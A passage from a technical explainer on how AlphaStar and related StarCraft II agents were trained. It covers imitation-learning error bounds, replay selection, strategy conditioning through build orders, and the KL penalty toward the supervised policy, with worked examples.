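where R is the largest total reward available in a game. The square appears when the player can gain or lose something at every decision, because then R itself grows with T. In StarCraft II the reward is a single win or loss, so R is fixed and the limit grows only in proportion to length. This alone isn't much comfort. With 1,250 decisions and one serious mistake per thousand, the limit still allows the policy to lose every game.

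Foster and colleagues then prove a better result for policies trained with the logarithmic loss, which AlphaStar used. If the total reward is bounded and the network is able to represent the expert's policy, the number of example games needed doesn't grow with the length of the game at all. The proof treats a whole game as one unit instead of counting mistakes move by move. KL divergence gives an idea of why this works. The game's rules and the opponent behave the same way whoever is playing, so their probabilities cancel, and what remains is

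KL(human games ‖ policy's games) = the KL(human ‖ policy) at each decision, added up over a typical human game

Minimizing the logarithmic loss reduces the sum on the right. If that sum is D nats per game, the policy's win rate can differ from the human win rate by at most √(D/2), however long the game is.

But the theorem guarantees a win rate within ten percentage points of the humans' only if D is below 0.02 nats for the entire game, or about 0.000016 nats per decision. AlphaStar's supervised agents were much weaker than the players in their fine-tuning data, so their D was probably far higher. The theorem therefore doesn't explain how well AlphaStar did, though it does remove the reason to expect failure in every long game.

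StarCraft II also doesn't meet the conditions very well. The "expert" is many thousands of people with different habits and levels of skill, and no network represents that mixture exactly. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) concludes that errors can build up again when the network can't represent the expert, and that efficient training methods can only partly prevent this. But StarCraft II actions are choices from a list or a grid, and according to *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), errors tend to be mild in such settings, while in continuous control, such as steering a robot arm, they can grow exponentially with the length of the task.

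### More games or better players?

AlphaStar Unplugged, the 2023 benchmark by Mathieu and colleagues, is the best source for judging which replays are worth training on. It used about 1.4 million games from players above 3,500 MMR, or 2.8 million episodes counting each player's side separately. One network played all three races. The researchers trained it on different selections of episodes and measured its win rate against the Elite bot.

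| Main training data | Episodes | Fine-tuning | Win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Above 3,500 MMR, wins and losses | 2,776,466 | none | 84% |
| Above 6,000 MMR, wins and losses | 64,894 | none | 65% |
| Above 6,000 MMR, wins only | 32,447 | none | 51% |
| Above 3,500 MMR, wins and losses | 2,776,466 | 21,836 wins above 6,200 MMR | 89% |

Training only on elite players gave a worse agent than training on everybody, and leaving out the losers made it worse still. Mathieu and colleagues attribute this to the smaller number of episodes, and their other results support this explanation. Training on a tenth of the full data, about 280,000 episodes, gave a win rate close to the best, but the win rate fell significantly with less data. The elite set contains only 2.3% of the episodes, and leaving out the losers halves it, so both sets are small enough for quantity to matter.

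These results fit Irpan's idea that mistakes are useful training data, but they don't test it, because the elite sets had more skilled players and fewer episodes. A fair test would compare 65,000 elite episodes with 65,000 ordinary ones. The researchers also had the resources for only one training run per setting, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

Fine-tuning gets around the shortage by first teaching the network how the game works from the full data, then training it to play more like the best players. Mathieu and colleagues started this second phase with a learning rate 50 times lower and ran it for a billion decisions. The 21,836 winning episodes contain about 27 million decisions, so the network saw each one roughly 36 times. Training on so few games from the start would probably have led it to memorise them.

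They also gave the network the rating of the player it was copying, and set this to the highest value when the agent played. This let the network learn from weaker players without having to play like them. They tried the same with results, training the network with an input for whether the player had won and setting it to a win when the agent played, but this made no difference. One reason may be that winning is weak evidence of skill on a ladder that matches people of similar strength, since a beginner who beats another beginner is still much weaker than a professional who loses.

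Mathieu and colleagues describe the cloned policy as a smoothed version of all the players in the data, even with the rating as an input. A small change to how the agent picked its actions gives some idea of how much this smoothing weakened its play. Normally the agent drew each action at random with the probabilities the network gave. When the researchers raised each probability to the power 1.25 and rescaled them, which turns a 90/10 split into about 94/6, the win rate rose from 84% to 88%, and for the fine-tuned agent from 90% to 95%. The network was unchanged and the agent only took unlikely actions less often, so some of its losses must have come from choices that were rare in the human data or that the network had rated too highly.

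Methods that also learned from the recorded results, still without playing new games during training, won up to 98% of their games against the bot. They scored 63 to 93 Elo points higher than fine-tuned cloning in the full evaluation.

### Which moments to learn from

Tencent's second StarCraft II project found a large gain in the choice of moments within games. Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *TStarBot-X*, trained a Zerg agent on 309,571 replays of Zerg mirror games in which at least one player was above 3,500 MMR. Plain imitation won 68% of games against the Elite bot. The researchers then changed how much each kind of action counted in training:

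- Doing nothing counted for a fifth as much as before.
- "Smart", the all-purpose right-click command, counted for a quarter as much.
- An action that appeared less than once per replay on average counted for more. Its weight was the number of replays divided by the number of times the action appeared, up to a maximum of 10.

With these weights, the win rate rose to 85%. Fine-tuning on 1,500 replays with at least one player above 6,200 MMR then brought it to 90%.

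The rare actions include many of the decisions that shape a game. A player might order a key building once and right-click hundreds of times, so in plain imitation the right-clicks dominate the loss, and mistakes in ordering the building barely affect it. But the weights also change what the policy learns. The policy that minimizes the weighted loss gives each action a probability proportional to its weight times its human frequency. If humans take an action 1% of the time and it has a weight of 10, while all the alternatives have a weight of 1, the policy should take it about 9% of the time. The Tencent agent played better partly because it copied human play less faithfully.

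Memory had a similar effect in AlphaStar Unplugged. A network with an LSTM, the type of memory AlphaStar used in 2019, predicted human actions better than a network with no memory, but won only 70% of its games against the Elite bot, while the network with no memory won 84%. One possible reason is that a human's last few actions are a good guide to the next one, so a network with memory can predict well by continuing whatever the player was doing. When the network plays by itself, the last few actions are its own, so it may continue its own mistakes. A network with a transformer, a more recent design, did about as well as the one with no memory, and won 89% of its games with twice as much training.

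### Replays in 2025 and 2026

The closest recent parallel to AlphaStar's imitation stage is *Faynt* (Janati, Kuzmin and colleagues, 2026), which trained networks on about 840,000 replays of the fighting game Super Smash Bros. Melee, all from ranked players at Platinum level or above. The policy makes 60 decisions per second, so a one-minute fight has 3,600, almost three times as many as AlphaStar made in a whole game. After the main training, the researchers continued training on ordinary replays, then narrowed the data in steps to winners from the highest rank, with some from the rank below.

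This extra training raised the larger network's win rate from 45.4% to 80.9% in 152 games against other programs. A network with about a seventh as many weights went from 32.2% to 69.7%, with some additional training to match the larger network's action probabilities. Both networks also won more often after losing the first life, which is some evidence that they had become better at recovering. But the elite replays may not account for all of the improvement. In the first round of extra training, about 90% of the improvement in predicting players of all levels came while the networks were still learning from ordinary replays.

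After this training, the smaller network had a win rate 24 percentage points higher than the larger network had before it, even though it was slightly worse at predicting human actions overall. Janati and colleagues found that prediction loss was a better guide to playing strength when measured only on high-ranked winners. Ordering the four networks by that loss gave the same ranking as their win rates.

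Recent imitation work in StarCraft II has used language models and far less data. Ahn, Kim and Choi (2025), in *Society of Mind Meets Real-Time Strategy*, fine-tuned small language models on professional replays, using 30,800 to 39,900 training examples per race. They sorted each race's examples into three groups by the kind of army the player built, and trained one model on each group. Each model proposes a plan for the next three minutes and gives reasons for it, and a larger language model, GPT-4o mini, combines the proposals.

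Against the Elite bot, Ahn and colleagues' system won 48% to 82% of its games as Protoss, depending on the opponent's race, but at most 14% as Zerg and 10% as Terran. In Protoss mirror games it won 48%, compared with 96% for AlphaStar's fine-tuned imitation agent in 2019. The two systems' tasks were quite different, because Ahn and colleagues' system mostly chooses what to build and doesn't control units in detail. They attribute its poor Terran results to this limitation.

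Other projects train models to predict how a game will develop instead of what a player will do. *World Models for Policy Refinement in StarCraft II* (2026) uses no human replays, only 100 games that a scripted program played against the built-in bots. *Esports World Model Dataset* (2026) includes human StarCraft II games and records what each player could see and what they only remembered from earlier. Nobody appears to have published a stronger agent trained purely to imitate human StarCraft II players, down to the control of individual units, since AlphaStar Unplugged in 2023.

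## Conditioning on build orders to keep strategies varied

The players in AlphaStar's replays followed many different strategies, and DeepMind wanted agents that could use all of them and defend against them. But imitation can blend separate strategies together, and reinforcement learning can drop all but one.

Imitation can blur distinct plans together. Suppose an opening consists of three choices. Half of the players choose A every time because they plan an early attack, and the other half choose B every time because they plan to expand. A policy that matches the human frequencies at each choice but ignores its earlier choices would play AAA or BBB in only 25% of games. In the other 75%, it would play a mixture that no human played. *Learning a Behavioral Repertoire from Demonstrations* (Justesen, González Duque and colleagues, 2019) describes the product of ordinary imitation as a single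 "average" policy.

AlphaStar's network has a memory of its earlier actions and receives its own buildings as input, so it should do much better than this. But a player has a plan before any sign of it appears on the map. A player saving for a second base looks the same, for a while, as one saving for a barracks, so the policy has to guess which plan it is copying.

Reinforcement learning causes a different problem because it can remove a plan that the agent learned from humans, even one that would have won more games in the end. As with the air units, a plan that the agent plays badly at first becomes rarer and gets even less practice.

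A DeepMind experiment may show something similar. When Vinyals and colleagues doubled the number of actions an agent could take per minute, its Elo after reinforcement learning fell from 1,540 to 1,411. With no limit, it was 1,392. They suggest the faster agents may have put more effort into refining unit control than into learning diverse strategies.

### What z contains

DeepMind dealt with both problems by giving the network a summary of a plan as an extra input. This summary, the strategy statistic z, comes from one player's side of one human game and has two parts:

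- The build order: the first 20 buildings and units the player constructed, in sequence.
- The cumulative statistics: the units, buildings, effects and upgrades that were present during the game. Effects are temporary abilities that cover an area, such as a damaging storm.

The build order and the cumulative statistics cover different stretches of the game. If a Terran player harasses the opponent with invisible Banshees, the build order records the early buildings that prepare for this. The cumulative statistics include the Banshees and the invisibility upgrade, even if they came after the first 20 items.

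With z as an input, the policy becomes π(a | s, z), the probability of action a in situation s given the plan z. Choi notes that z could also count as an extra part of the agent's first observation.

### Using z in imitation

During imitation, z came from the same game that the network was learning to predict, so it contained information about what the player would do later. In the example with two plans, a network without z has to give A and B equal probability at the first choice, for a loss of 0.693 nats. A network with z can predict the plan and bring that loss close to zero. The network therefore learns to use z without any extra reward at this stage, because z improves its predictions. When the network later plays by itself, z works as an instruction.

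Setting z to zero in a random 10% of cases trained the network to play without a specified plan as well as with one. When z is zero, the network has no plan to follow, so it has to fall back on the mixture of plans in the human data.

Conditioning on z doesn't seem to have made the imitation agents weaker. Han and colleagues tested their supervised Zerg agent with z set to zero and with z drawn from a set of 174 values taken from human games. It won 90% of its games against the Elite bot in both cases.

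A simpler way to get varied play would be to sort the replays by strategy and train a separate network on each group. Justesen and colleagues compared the two approaches using 7,777 games between Terran and Zerg. They described each Terran player's style by the proportions of 15 unit types in the army, compressed into two numbers. One network learned from all the games with the two numbers as an input, and the others each learned from one cluster of similar games. The networks chose only what to build or research, and scripts did the rest. Each version played 100 games against an easy built-in bot.

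| Style | Replays in the cluster | Wins, separate network | Wins, one network with a style input |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early attacks with fast vehicles | 189 | 3 | 27 |
| Marines only | 74 | 7 | 76 |
| Many marines with siege tanks | 149 | 18 | 47 |
| Mixed army with fewer marines | 97 | 0 | 16 |

An ordinary imitation network, trained on all the games without a style input, won 41. The separate networks did worse in every style, probably because they had so few games to learn from. The network with a style input could learn the basics from all 7,777 games and still play differently on request. It built an average of 81 marines per game when set to the marines-only style and 2 when set to the style with fast vehicles.

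The network predicted human choices about as well with the style input (48.2% correct) as without it (48.1%), so prediction accuracy is a poor measure of how much control such an input gives. The control was imperfect. For three of the four styles, the separate networks came closer to the requested mix of units than the network with the style input did.

Ahn and colleagues' 2025 system uses a separate language model for each kind of army, which is the approach that did badly here. But its models were already trained on a lot of other text, so small sets of examples may have hurt them less.

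### Rewards for following z

During reinforcement learning, DeepMind gave the main agents a z drawn at random from human games. How often an agent practiced a plan therefore depended on how often humans had played it, and the agent kept practicing plans it played badly. The January 2019 league had relied partly on hand-written reward functions to make agents differ from each other, whereas z drew that variety from human games.

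An agent rewarded only for winning could learn to ignore z and play the same attack every time. To prevent this, DeepMind added pseudo-rewards, extra rewards for staying close to the sampled plan. These rewards use one distance measure for the build order and another for the cumulative statistics.

For build orders the measure is edit distance, the smallest number of changes that turns one sequence into another. In the standard version, a change means adding, removing or replacing one item. Here is an invented example with five items instead of 20:

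| Position | Sampled human build order | Agent's build order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | supply depot | supply depot |
| 2 | barracks | barracks |
| 3 | refinery | marine |
| 4 | reaper | refinery |
| 5 | command centre | reaper |

The agent trained an extra marine and hasn't yet built the command centre. Removing the marine and adding a command centre at the end makes the two sequences identical, so the edit distance is 2. Comparing them position by position would give three mismatches, because the extra marine pushed everything after it back by one place. In a list of 20, one extra item near the start could cause a mismatch at almost every later position, but the edit distance would still be 2. The agent therefore loses little reward for a small deviation from the build order.

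Hamming distance measures how far the agent's cumulative statistics are from the human's. It counts the entries in which two lists of equal length differ, where each entry records whether a particular kind of unit, building, effect or upgrade was present. If the human built Banshees and researched invisibility, and the agent only built Banshees, the missing upgrade adds 1 to the distance. The entries don't record quantity, so an agent that built one Banshee matches a human who built twenty on that entry.

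Both measures give the agent feedback on its plan as well as on the result. *SCC* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2021) describes a later Terran agent that used the same idea and calculated these rewards at every step. An agent that builds the wrong thing in the second minute can then learn from that without waiting for the result of the game.

Each type of pseudo-reward was active with a probability of 25%. If the draws were independent and made once per game, about 56% of games had neither type, 38% had one and 6% had both. Vinyals and colleagues don't explain the choice, but a likely reason is that an agent always rewarded for following the plan would stick to it even when the plan was losing.

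AlphaStar also had a separate value function for each type of reward, which estimated how much of that reward to expect. A pseudo-reward that is active only a quarter of the time would otherwise add noise to the estimate of who is winning.

These estimates take z into account, which matters for keeping weaker plans alive. Suppose z calls for a plan that wins 35% of its games. The expected reward is then 0.35 − 0.65 = −0.3, so a win is 1.3 better than expected and a loss is 0.7 worse. Over many games these cancel out:

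0.35 × 1.3 − 0.65 × 0.7 = 0

Training therefore only strengthens the actions that make the plan go better than usual, without pushing the agent away from the plan just because it is weaker than the others. If the estimate were that of an even game regardless of z, the average would be −0.3, and training would discourage the plan as a whole.

### How varied the agents were

The supervised agents could build every unit in the game, and Vinyals and colleagues report that their play varied qualitatively from game to game. This shows that imitation preserved the full range of options, although an agent that can build a unit may not use it as part of a sensible plan.

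Wang and colleagues made a more detailed comparison, using 400 games their own supervised agent played against itself and 400 human games on the same map. They counted the bases, workers and barracks in each game and calculated the share of marines among all the units trained. All four distributions had similar shapes for the agent and the humans, so blurring may be a smaller problem in practice than in the example with A and B. But a policy can match humans on each measure separately and still produce combinations that no human would.

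The evidence that z kept strategies varied during reinforcement learning is weaker. AlphaStar's league contained many different armies, but Vinyals and colleagues report that the exploiters, which looked for weaknesses in other agents, explored new combinations of units rapidly, unlike the main agents. According to Han and colleagues, only the main agents used z. Much of the variety in the league therefore came from agents that were not conditioned on a human game.

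Han and colleagues also found that AlphaStar's methods did not guarantee variety. Their first league followed AlphaStar's configuration but generated games at 1/73 of AlphaStar's speed and learned from them at 1/30. In several attempts, the main agent settled within a few days on an early attack with either Zerglings or Roaches, a sturdier ground unit. The whole league also used few types of units and upgrades.

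The smaller scale and the restriction to Zerg mirror games, which leave less room for new strategies, may both help explain this. To get more variety, Han and colleagues fine-tuned copies of their supervised agent on six sets of replays, each built around one unit or tactic, and started some exploiters from these copies. Each copy had first learned from the full data, which avoided the main weakness of the separate networks in Justesen and colleagues' experiment.

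In Wang and colleagues' league, the main agent only partly followed the human plan, z, that it was given. They think this is probably because there were hundreds of plans and it trained on too few examples of each. Its win rate still depended on the plan, ranging from 35% to 65% against a copy that chose freely. Some human plans therefore beat the agent's own choice, although they may have worked only as counters to what the copy usually played.

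Wang and colleagues used this to train exploiters. Each new exploiter began as a copy of the current main agent, rather than of the supervised agent, and was rewarded for following one chosen plan or a small set of them. One plan was the reaper rush, an early Terran attack common among human players. Exploiters rewarded only for winning rarely discovered it and played it well. Once other exploiters had learned it from z, the main agent learned to defend against it, and the defence also worked against people.

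Rewards for following human build orders didn't confine the agent to human strategies. In a live match in June 2020, Wang and colleagues' agent beat the professional player TIME with large numbers of landed Vikings, Terran fighter aircraft that can also fight on the ground. Human players had seldom used this strategy, and some adopted it afterwards.

### Validation agents and the online games

DeepMind also used z to create opponents for testing. It trained 17 validation agents, each with z fixed to a hand-picked strategy. These strategies included building flying units early and the cannon rush, in which a Protoss player attacks by building defensive cannons next to the enemy's base. These agents trained without exploiters, and the main agents never met them in training.

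A main agent counted as having beaten a validation agent if it won more than 80 of 160 games. The share of validation agents that the main agents beat rose steadily over the 44 days. (The caption of the chart in Vinyals and colleagues' paper describes the reverse, but the label on the axis and the main text agree that the main agents improved.)

This is good evidence that the main agents became better at handling strategies they hadn't trained against, but weaker evidence of how varied their own play was. The test strategies also came from the same kind of description the main agents had practised with, so they were probably less surprising than a new human idea would be.

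The agents that reached Grandmaster level on Battle.net played without z and chose their own strategies, so z could only have affected their ratings through training. DeepMind's smaller experiments suggest that it did help, with a gain of 140 Elo. It may have done so by giving agents more varied opponents. Main agents played at least 35% of their training games against current main agents, so when one followed an unusual human plan, another got practice against it. The same network also played with and without z, so it could use skills learned while following a plan when it chose its own strategy. The KL penalty toward the supervised agent, DeepMind's other means of preserving variety, applied during training whether or not the agent had a z.

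### What a build order leaves out

Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the statistics took knowledge of StarCraft. The choice relies on knowing that openings and unit types distinguish one strategy from another, and that edit distance suits a sequence in which small delays hardly matter. The general method could work in other games, but each would need its own version of z. Even within StarCraft II, z can be defined differently. Han and colleagues also include the coordinates of each item in the build order, which matter for a cannon rush, where a player attacks by building cannons near the enemy's base instead of using them to defend their own.

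A larger limitation is that z describes what a player built but not why. Suppose a human player scouts, sees enemy aircraft and builds anti-aircraft units. The z from that game includes those units but not the aircraft. An agent that later receives this z may face an opponent with no aircraft, but the pseudo-reward still favours building anti-aircraft units. The cumulative statistics are more prone to this problem than the build order because they cover the whole game, including all the player's responses to the opponent.

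Conditioning on z also affects what the network learns in imitation. When z includes anti-aircraft units, the network can predict them without using information about whether the player has seen any aircraft. Omitting z in 10% of cases counteracts this, because the network then has to base its predictions on the game itself. Nobody appears to have measured how much z harmed AlphaStar's scouting or reactions.

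The rating input in AlphaStar Unplugged is a simpler form of conditioning, and it needs no knowledge of strategy because the ladder already supplies a rating for every player. Mathieu and colleagues compare it to return-conditioned behaviour cloning, which uses the final reward as the input. A rating also has an obvious best setting when the agent plays, while no single z is best against every opponent. But two players at 6,500 MMR may prefer completely different openings, and their rating alone doesn't identify which style the network is copying.

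## The KL penalty toward the supervised agent during reinforcement learning

The rewards for following z depend only on what an agent builds, while the KL penalty also covers how the agent scouts, where it puts its buildings and which units it sends into a fight. The supervised agent stays fixed during this stage and serves as an anchor policy, toward which the penalty pulls the learner.

### The full loss

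Vinyals and colleagues describe the loss in words, as a weighted sum. Written out, it looks like this:

loss = Σₖ (aₖ · policy termₖ + bₖ · value termₖ) + u · UPGO + λ · KL − η · entropy

The sum runs over the rewards, so k stands for either winning or one of the pseudo-rewards. The letters a, b, u, λ and η are weights.

- The policy term is the usual reinforcement learning update, applied to reward k.
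- The value term trains the estimate of how much of reward k to expect.
- UPGO, short for "upgoing policy update", is a second policy term that learns mainly from stretches of good play.
- The KL term is the penalty for departing from the supervised agent.
- Entropy measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability over actions. Because of the minus sign, a more random policy has a lower loss.

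*An Introduction of mini-AlphaStar* (2021), which describes a smaller version built from DeepMind's paper and pseudocode, uses the same ingredients.

The policy terms are computed from slightly old data. The machines that play the games fetch new weights every 10 seconds, and the learner uses each stretch of play twice, so the policy has usually changed since it chose the actions. The standard correction, V-trace, multiplies each update by the ratio of the action's new probability to its old one, capped at 1. These ratios shrink quickly when actions have many parts. If the action type, the delay and the remaining parts each have a ratio of 0.8, the ratio for the whole action is 0.51, and the product over ten decisions is about 0.001, which would leave almost nothing to learn from. DeepMind therefore treated the type, the delay and the other parts as independent and updated them separately.

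UPGO can reinforce a good decision even when a later mistake loses the game. Suppose an agent in an even position, with an expected reward of 0, launches an attack that raises the expected reward to 0.3. The agent then makes a mistake that lowers the expected reward to −0.2, and it goes on to lose. Training on the final result of −1 would make the attack less probable. UPGO follows the game forward only while the agent's decisions are at least as good as expected. It stops at the mistake and uses the estimate of 0.3 instead of the final result, so the attack becomes more probable.

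Of these terms, only the pseudo-rewards and the KL term are based on human play. UPGO and the ordinary policy term reinforce whatever has worked against the current opponents, and the KL term limits how far they can move the policy from the supervised agent.

### Computing the penalty in the agent's own games

The training program can't add up a KL divergence over 10²⁶ actions, but it doesn't have to, because the network chooses the parts of an action one at a time. The penalty can use the same split:

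KL = KL(type) + KL(delay, given the type) + KL(units, given the type and delay) + …

Each piece of the KL penalty is a sum over a manageable list, such as several hundred action types or 65,536 grid cells. Selecting units is more complicated because an order can go to many of them. The network picks them one by one, so each pick has its own probabilities to compare. *Deciphering AlphaStar on StarCraft II* (Yekun, 2019) gives a limit of 64 picks.

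As with the imitation loss, the size of each part of the KL penalty has little to do with how much that part matters for winning, so a designer who cares mostly about strategy could weight the action type more heavily than the other parts.

During reinforcement learning, the training program computes the penalty in situations reached by the agent or by a copy of it from a few seconds earlier, so the penalty can correct the agent in positions that never occur in the replays. But the supervised agent's probabilities in those positions are extrapolated from human play and may be poor. The penalty also has no effect in situations the agent no longer reaches. If an agent stops building aircraft, the penalty still affects its decision whether to build them, but no longer affects how it flies them.

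The comparison is harder because the supervised agent's prediction depends on what happened earlier in the game, which its LSTM stores as a list of numbers that the network has learned to interpret. *Applying supervised and reinforcement learning methods to create neural-network-based agents* (2021), which describes a small independent StarCraft II project, gives two solutions. The first is to run the supervised network later, on stored stretches of play, starting from the learner's memory. This takes little compute, but the way the learner stores information may change during training until the supervised network can no longer interpret it correctly. The second is to run both networks throughout the game and save the supervised network's probabilities at each decision. This lets each network keep its own memory but takes more compute.

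The same project also considered keeping the agent close to human play by alternating reinforcement learning with more training on replays. This keeps the network good at predicting humans in positions humans reach, whereas the KL penalty applies in positions the agent reaches. One of the project's three agents trained without a KL penalty and developed the most unusual strategy, which the project attributes to the missing penalty. This evidence is anecdotal, since there were only about 500,000 stretches of play to learn from.

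### Which order, and how strong?

KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions, and the AlphaStar paper doesn't specify which order DeepMind used. It refers to "the KL divergence between the supervised and current policy" and leaves the formula to separate pseudocode. The paper also gives no value for λ and doesn't mention an extra penalty on the action type early in the game, when the build order is decided, so all three details remain unconfirmed.

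Some indirect evidence supports the order with the anchor first. Vinyals and colleagues call the method "distillation towards an imitation policy" and cite two papers from 2016, *Policy Distillation* and *Actor-Mimic*. Distillation began as a way to compress models, in which a small student network learns to reproduce the output probabilities of a large teacher network or of several teachers combined. Both papers extended it to networks that play Atari games, and in both, one student could learn several games from separate teachers.

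Yekun summarises the three losses that *Policy Distillation* compared. The student can learn to predict the teacher's best action, reproduce the teacher's value for every action, or match probabilities computed from those values by minimising a KL divergence. Learning only the best action discards information when several actions are almost equally good, and the raw values can be hard to match because they have no fixed scale. The teacher's distribution is the first argument of the KL divergence, as in behaviour cloning, but here the student sees the teacher's probability for every action instead of a single action.

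Han and colleagues used distillation in their StarCraft II project, with hand-written rules as the teacher. In a few critical situations, the rules put all the probability on the correct action or a small set of correct actions, such as constructing the building that a desired unit requires. This kind of distillation only works with the teacher as the first argument of the KL divergence, for the same reason that behaviour cloning only works with the human action first.

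AlphaStar used distillation for a different purpose. The teacher and student were the same size, and the student was supposed to become much stronger than the teacher. The weight λ therefore had to be low enough for the agent to depart from human play when doing so won games.

Reinforcement learning often puts the learner first in the KL divergence. RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, from a course on training language models, explains that the order follows from where the samples come from. Training on examples from a dataset corresponds to putting the data first, and training on the learner's own output corresponds to putting the learner first. A program that has only the agent's probability π and the anchor's probability μ for each action the agent took can estimate KL(π ‖ μ) by averaging ln(π/μ) over those actions. But AlphaStar's supervised agent gives a probability to every option for each part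 of an action, so DeepMind could have computed either order.

The weight may have differed between agents. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Matchmaking Policies*, a DeepMind patent application by Silver, Vinyals and Jaderberg (2020), describes weighting the parts of the loss differently for different agents in a league to make them more varied. The application covers a general method, so it doesn't establish that AlphaStar's agents had different values of λ. Designers can also adjust the weight during training. *RLHF Book* gives a rule from 2019 that raises the weight when the measured KL divergence is above a target and lowers it when the divergence is below.

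### The best policy under each order

A single decision is enough to show what the order changes. Let Q(a) be the expected reward after action a, and suppose for now that Q is known and fixed. The policy that minimises the reward and KL parts of the loss is the one that maximises

Σₐ π(a) Q(a) − λ · KL

At the maximum, moving a little probability from one action to another can't improve the total, so the derivative with respect to π(a) must be the same for every action.

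With the policy first, the penalty is λ Σ π(a) ln(π(a)/μ(a)), and the condition becomes

Q(a) − λ ln(π(a)/μ(a)) − λ = constant

Solving for π(a) gives

π(a) = μ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. The best policy is the human distribution with each probability multiplied by exp(Q/λ). Each time an action's value drops by λ, its probability relative to the other actions falls by a factor of e, or about 2.7.

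With the anchor first, the penalty is λ Σ μ(a) ln(μ(a)/π(a)), and the condition is

Q(a) + λ μ(a)/π(a) = c

for some constant c, which gives

π(a) = λ μ(a) / (c − Q(a))

The constant has a simple meaning. Multiplying the condition by π(a) and adding up over all actions gives c = V + λ, where V is the policy's average expected reward. So the formula can also be written

π(a) = μ(a) · λ / (λ + V − Q(a))

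An action exactly as good as the policy's average keeps its human frequency. An action worse than average by λ keeps half of that frequency, and one worse by 9λ keeps a tenth.

Now suppose humans open with air units 1% of the time and ground units 99% of the time. How much better must the air opening be before the agent plays it half the time? With the policy first, the factor exp(Q/λ) has to make up for odds of 99 to 1:

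advantage = λ ln 99 ≈ 4.6λ

With the anchor first, both actions must satisfy the condition with π = 0.5:

advantage = λ (0.99/0.5 − 0.01/0.5) = 1.96λ

The full comparison looks like this:

| Air opening compared with ground | Played, with KL(policy ‖ anchor) | Played, with KL(anchor ‖ policy) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10λ worse | 0.00005% | 0.09% |
| 5λ worse | 0.007% | 0.17% |
| λ worse | 0.37% | 0.50% |
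| equally good | 1% | 1% |
| λ better | 2.7% | 10% |
| 1.96λ better | 6.7% | 50% |
| 4.6λ better | 50% | 79% |
| 10λ better | 99.6% | 90% |

Suppose the penalty weight λ is 0.05. A win is worth 2 more than a loss, so for the policy to choose the air opening half the time, that opening must raise the win rate by 11.5 percentage points if the policy is the first argument of the KL divergence, and by about 5 if the anchor is.

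### Keeping rare strategies alive

The top half of the table matters most for preserving human strategies that are seldom useful, and the anchor-first order does much better there. In the earlier air plan example, a botched attempt won 40% of games while ground units won 50%, a difference of 0.2 in expected reward. If λ is 0.02, the air opening is 10λ worse for as long as the agent botches it. Over 10 million games, an agent at the policy-first optimum would try the opening about five times, while an agent at the anchor-first optimum would try it about 9,000 times. With 9,000 attempts, the agent has some chance of learning to fly the aircraft, which would make the opening worth playing more often.

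The anchor-first order also makes it easier to bring back a strategy that has almost disappeared. A network stores a number for each option, called a logit, and converts these numbers into probabilities. The forces on the logit of action a are:

- from the reward: π(a) · (Q(a) − V)
- from the anchor-first penalty: λ · (μ(a) − π(a))
- from the policy-first penalty: λ · π(a) · (KL(π ‖ μ) − ln(π(a)/μ(a)))

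If the air opening's probability has fallen to one in a million, the first and third forces are tiny, because both are multiplied by π(a). The anchor-first penalty still pushes the logit up with a force of almost 0.01λ, about a thousand times as much as the policy-first penalty. The anchor-first penalty has this effect even if the agent never tries the opening, because it acts directly on the probabilities at a decision the agent faces in every game.

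The anchor-first order does less than the policy-first order to stop an agent from doing things humans never do. If the supervised agent gives an action a probability of one in a million, the policy-first order requires an advantage of 13.8λ to make that action as likely as an ordinary alternative. The anchor-first order never requires more than 2λ, however rare the action is. This makes it suitable for training an agent to find new strategies while remembering old ones, but less suitable if the agent needs to stay recognisably human.

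These formulas give the policy that training would reach at one decision if the values stayed fixed. In a real game, Q changes as the agent and its opponents improve, and the networks can't adjust the agent's play in each situation independently. Entropy and errors in the value estimates also shift the result. AlphaStar added the KL term to the loss, whereas RLHF Book describes subtracting it from the reward, which trains an agent to avoid situations where it will later incur a penalty. AlphaStar's value functions estimated only the game's outcome and pseudo-rewards, so the KL term didn't train the agent to avoid a position merely because its play there would differ from a human's.

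### How the penalty differs from similar methods

All the agents in the league began with the supervised agent's weights, but this alone doesn't keep them close to human play. Starting weights determine what the agent tries first, but they can't bring back a strategy that early losses have made rare. The KL penalty applies throughout training. Without it (λ = 0 in the formulas), the best policy puts all its probability on the action with the highest current value.

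Like the KL penalty, an entropy bonus acts throughout training and discourages the agent from settling on one action. With n options, the entropy of a policy equals ln n minus its KL divergence from a uniform distribution, so an entropy bonus is equivalent to a policy-first KL penalty toward a policy that picks uniformly at random. A random policy is a bad reference for StarCraft II because most of the several hundred action types make no sense at a given moment, and a bonus for trying them all equally would mostly produce wasted actions. A penalty toward human play concentrates the agent's exploration on actions that players have found worthwhile.

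AlphaStar used both, and they partly conflict. With the policy-first order, adding an entropy bonus with weight η changes the optimum to

π(a) ∝ μ(a)^(λ/(λ+η)) · exp(Q(a)/(λ+η))

When the two weights are equal and the openings are equally good, the agent's odds are the square root of the human odds, so the agent chooses an opening 9% of the time if humans choose it 1% of the time. A much smaller η would barely change the human frequencies.

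The penalty also differs from a trust region, which limits how much a policy can change in one round of training. A trust region can use the same KL formula, but its reference is a recent copy of the learner instead of a fixed human policy. Han and colleagues added a trust-region term to their league to keep each agent close to its copy from the previous learning period, which lasted about 12 hours. They used the term for the last 15 days of a 57-day run, and the agents improved faster after it was added. This compares two parts of a single run, so other changes in the league may have contributed.

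Because the reference moves, the limits on each period add up. Take the policy-first formula and an air opening that is better by 0.46λ. With a fixed human anchor, the agent plays it 1.6% of the time, however long training lasts. If the reference is instead the policy from the previous period, the odds grow by the same factor every time:

| Periods of training | Fixed human anchor | Reference moves each period |
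| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| 10 | 1.6% | 50% |
| 20 | 1.6% | 99% |

A slightly worse opening disappears in the same way. A trust region therefore makes training steadier but does not preserve human play in the long run. The "magnets" in the Stratego programs are also trust regions when they follow the program's own strategy.

### Why exploiters went back to the supervised agent

The supervised agent also stayed involved through the exploiter resets, which followed this schedule:

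| Agent | When the league stores a copy | Reset to the supervised agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main agent | every 2 billion steps | never |
| Main exploiter | after beating all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | every time |
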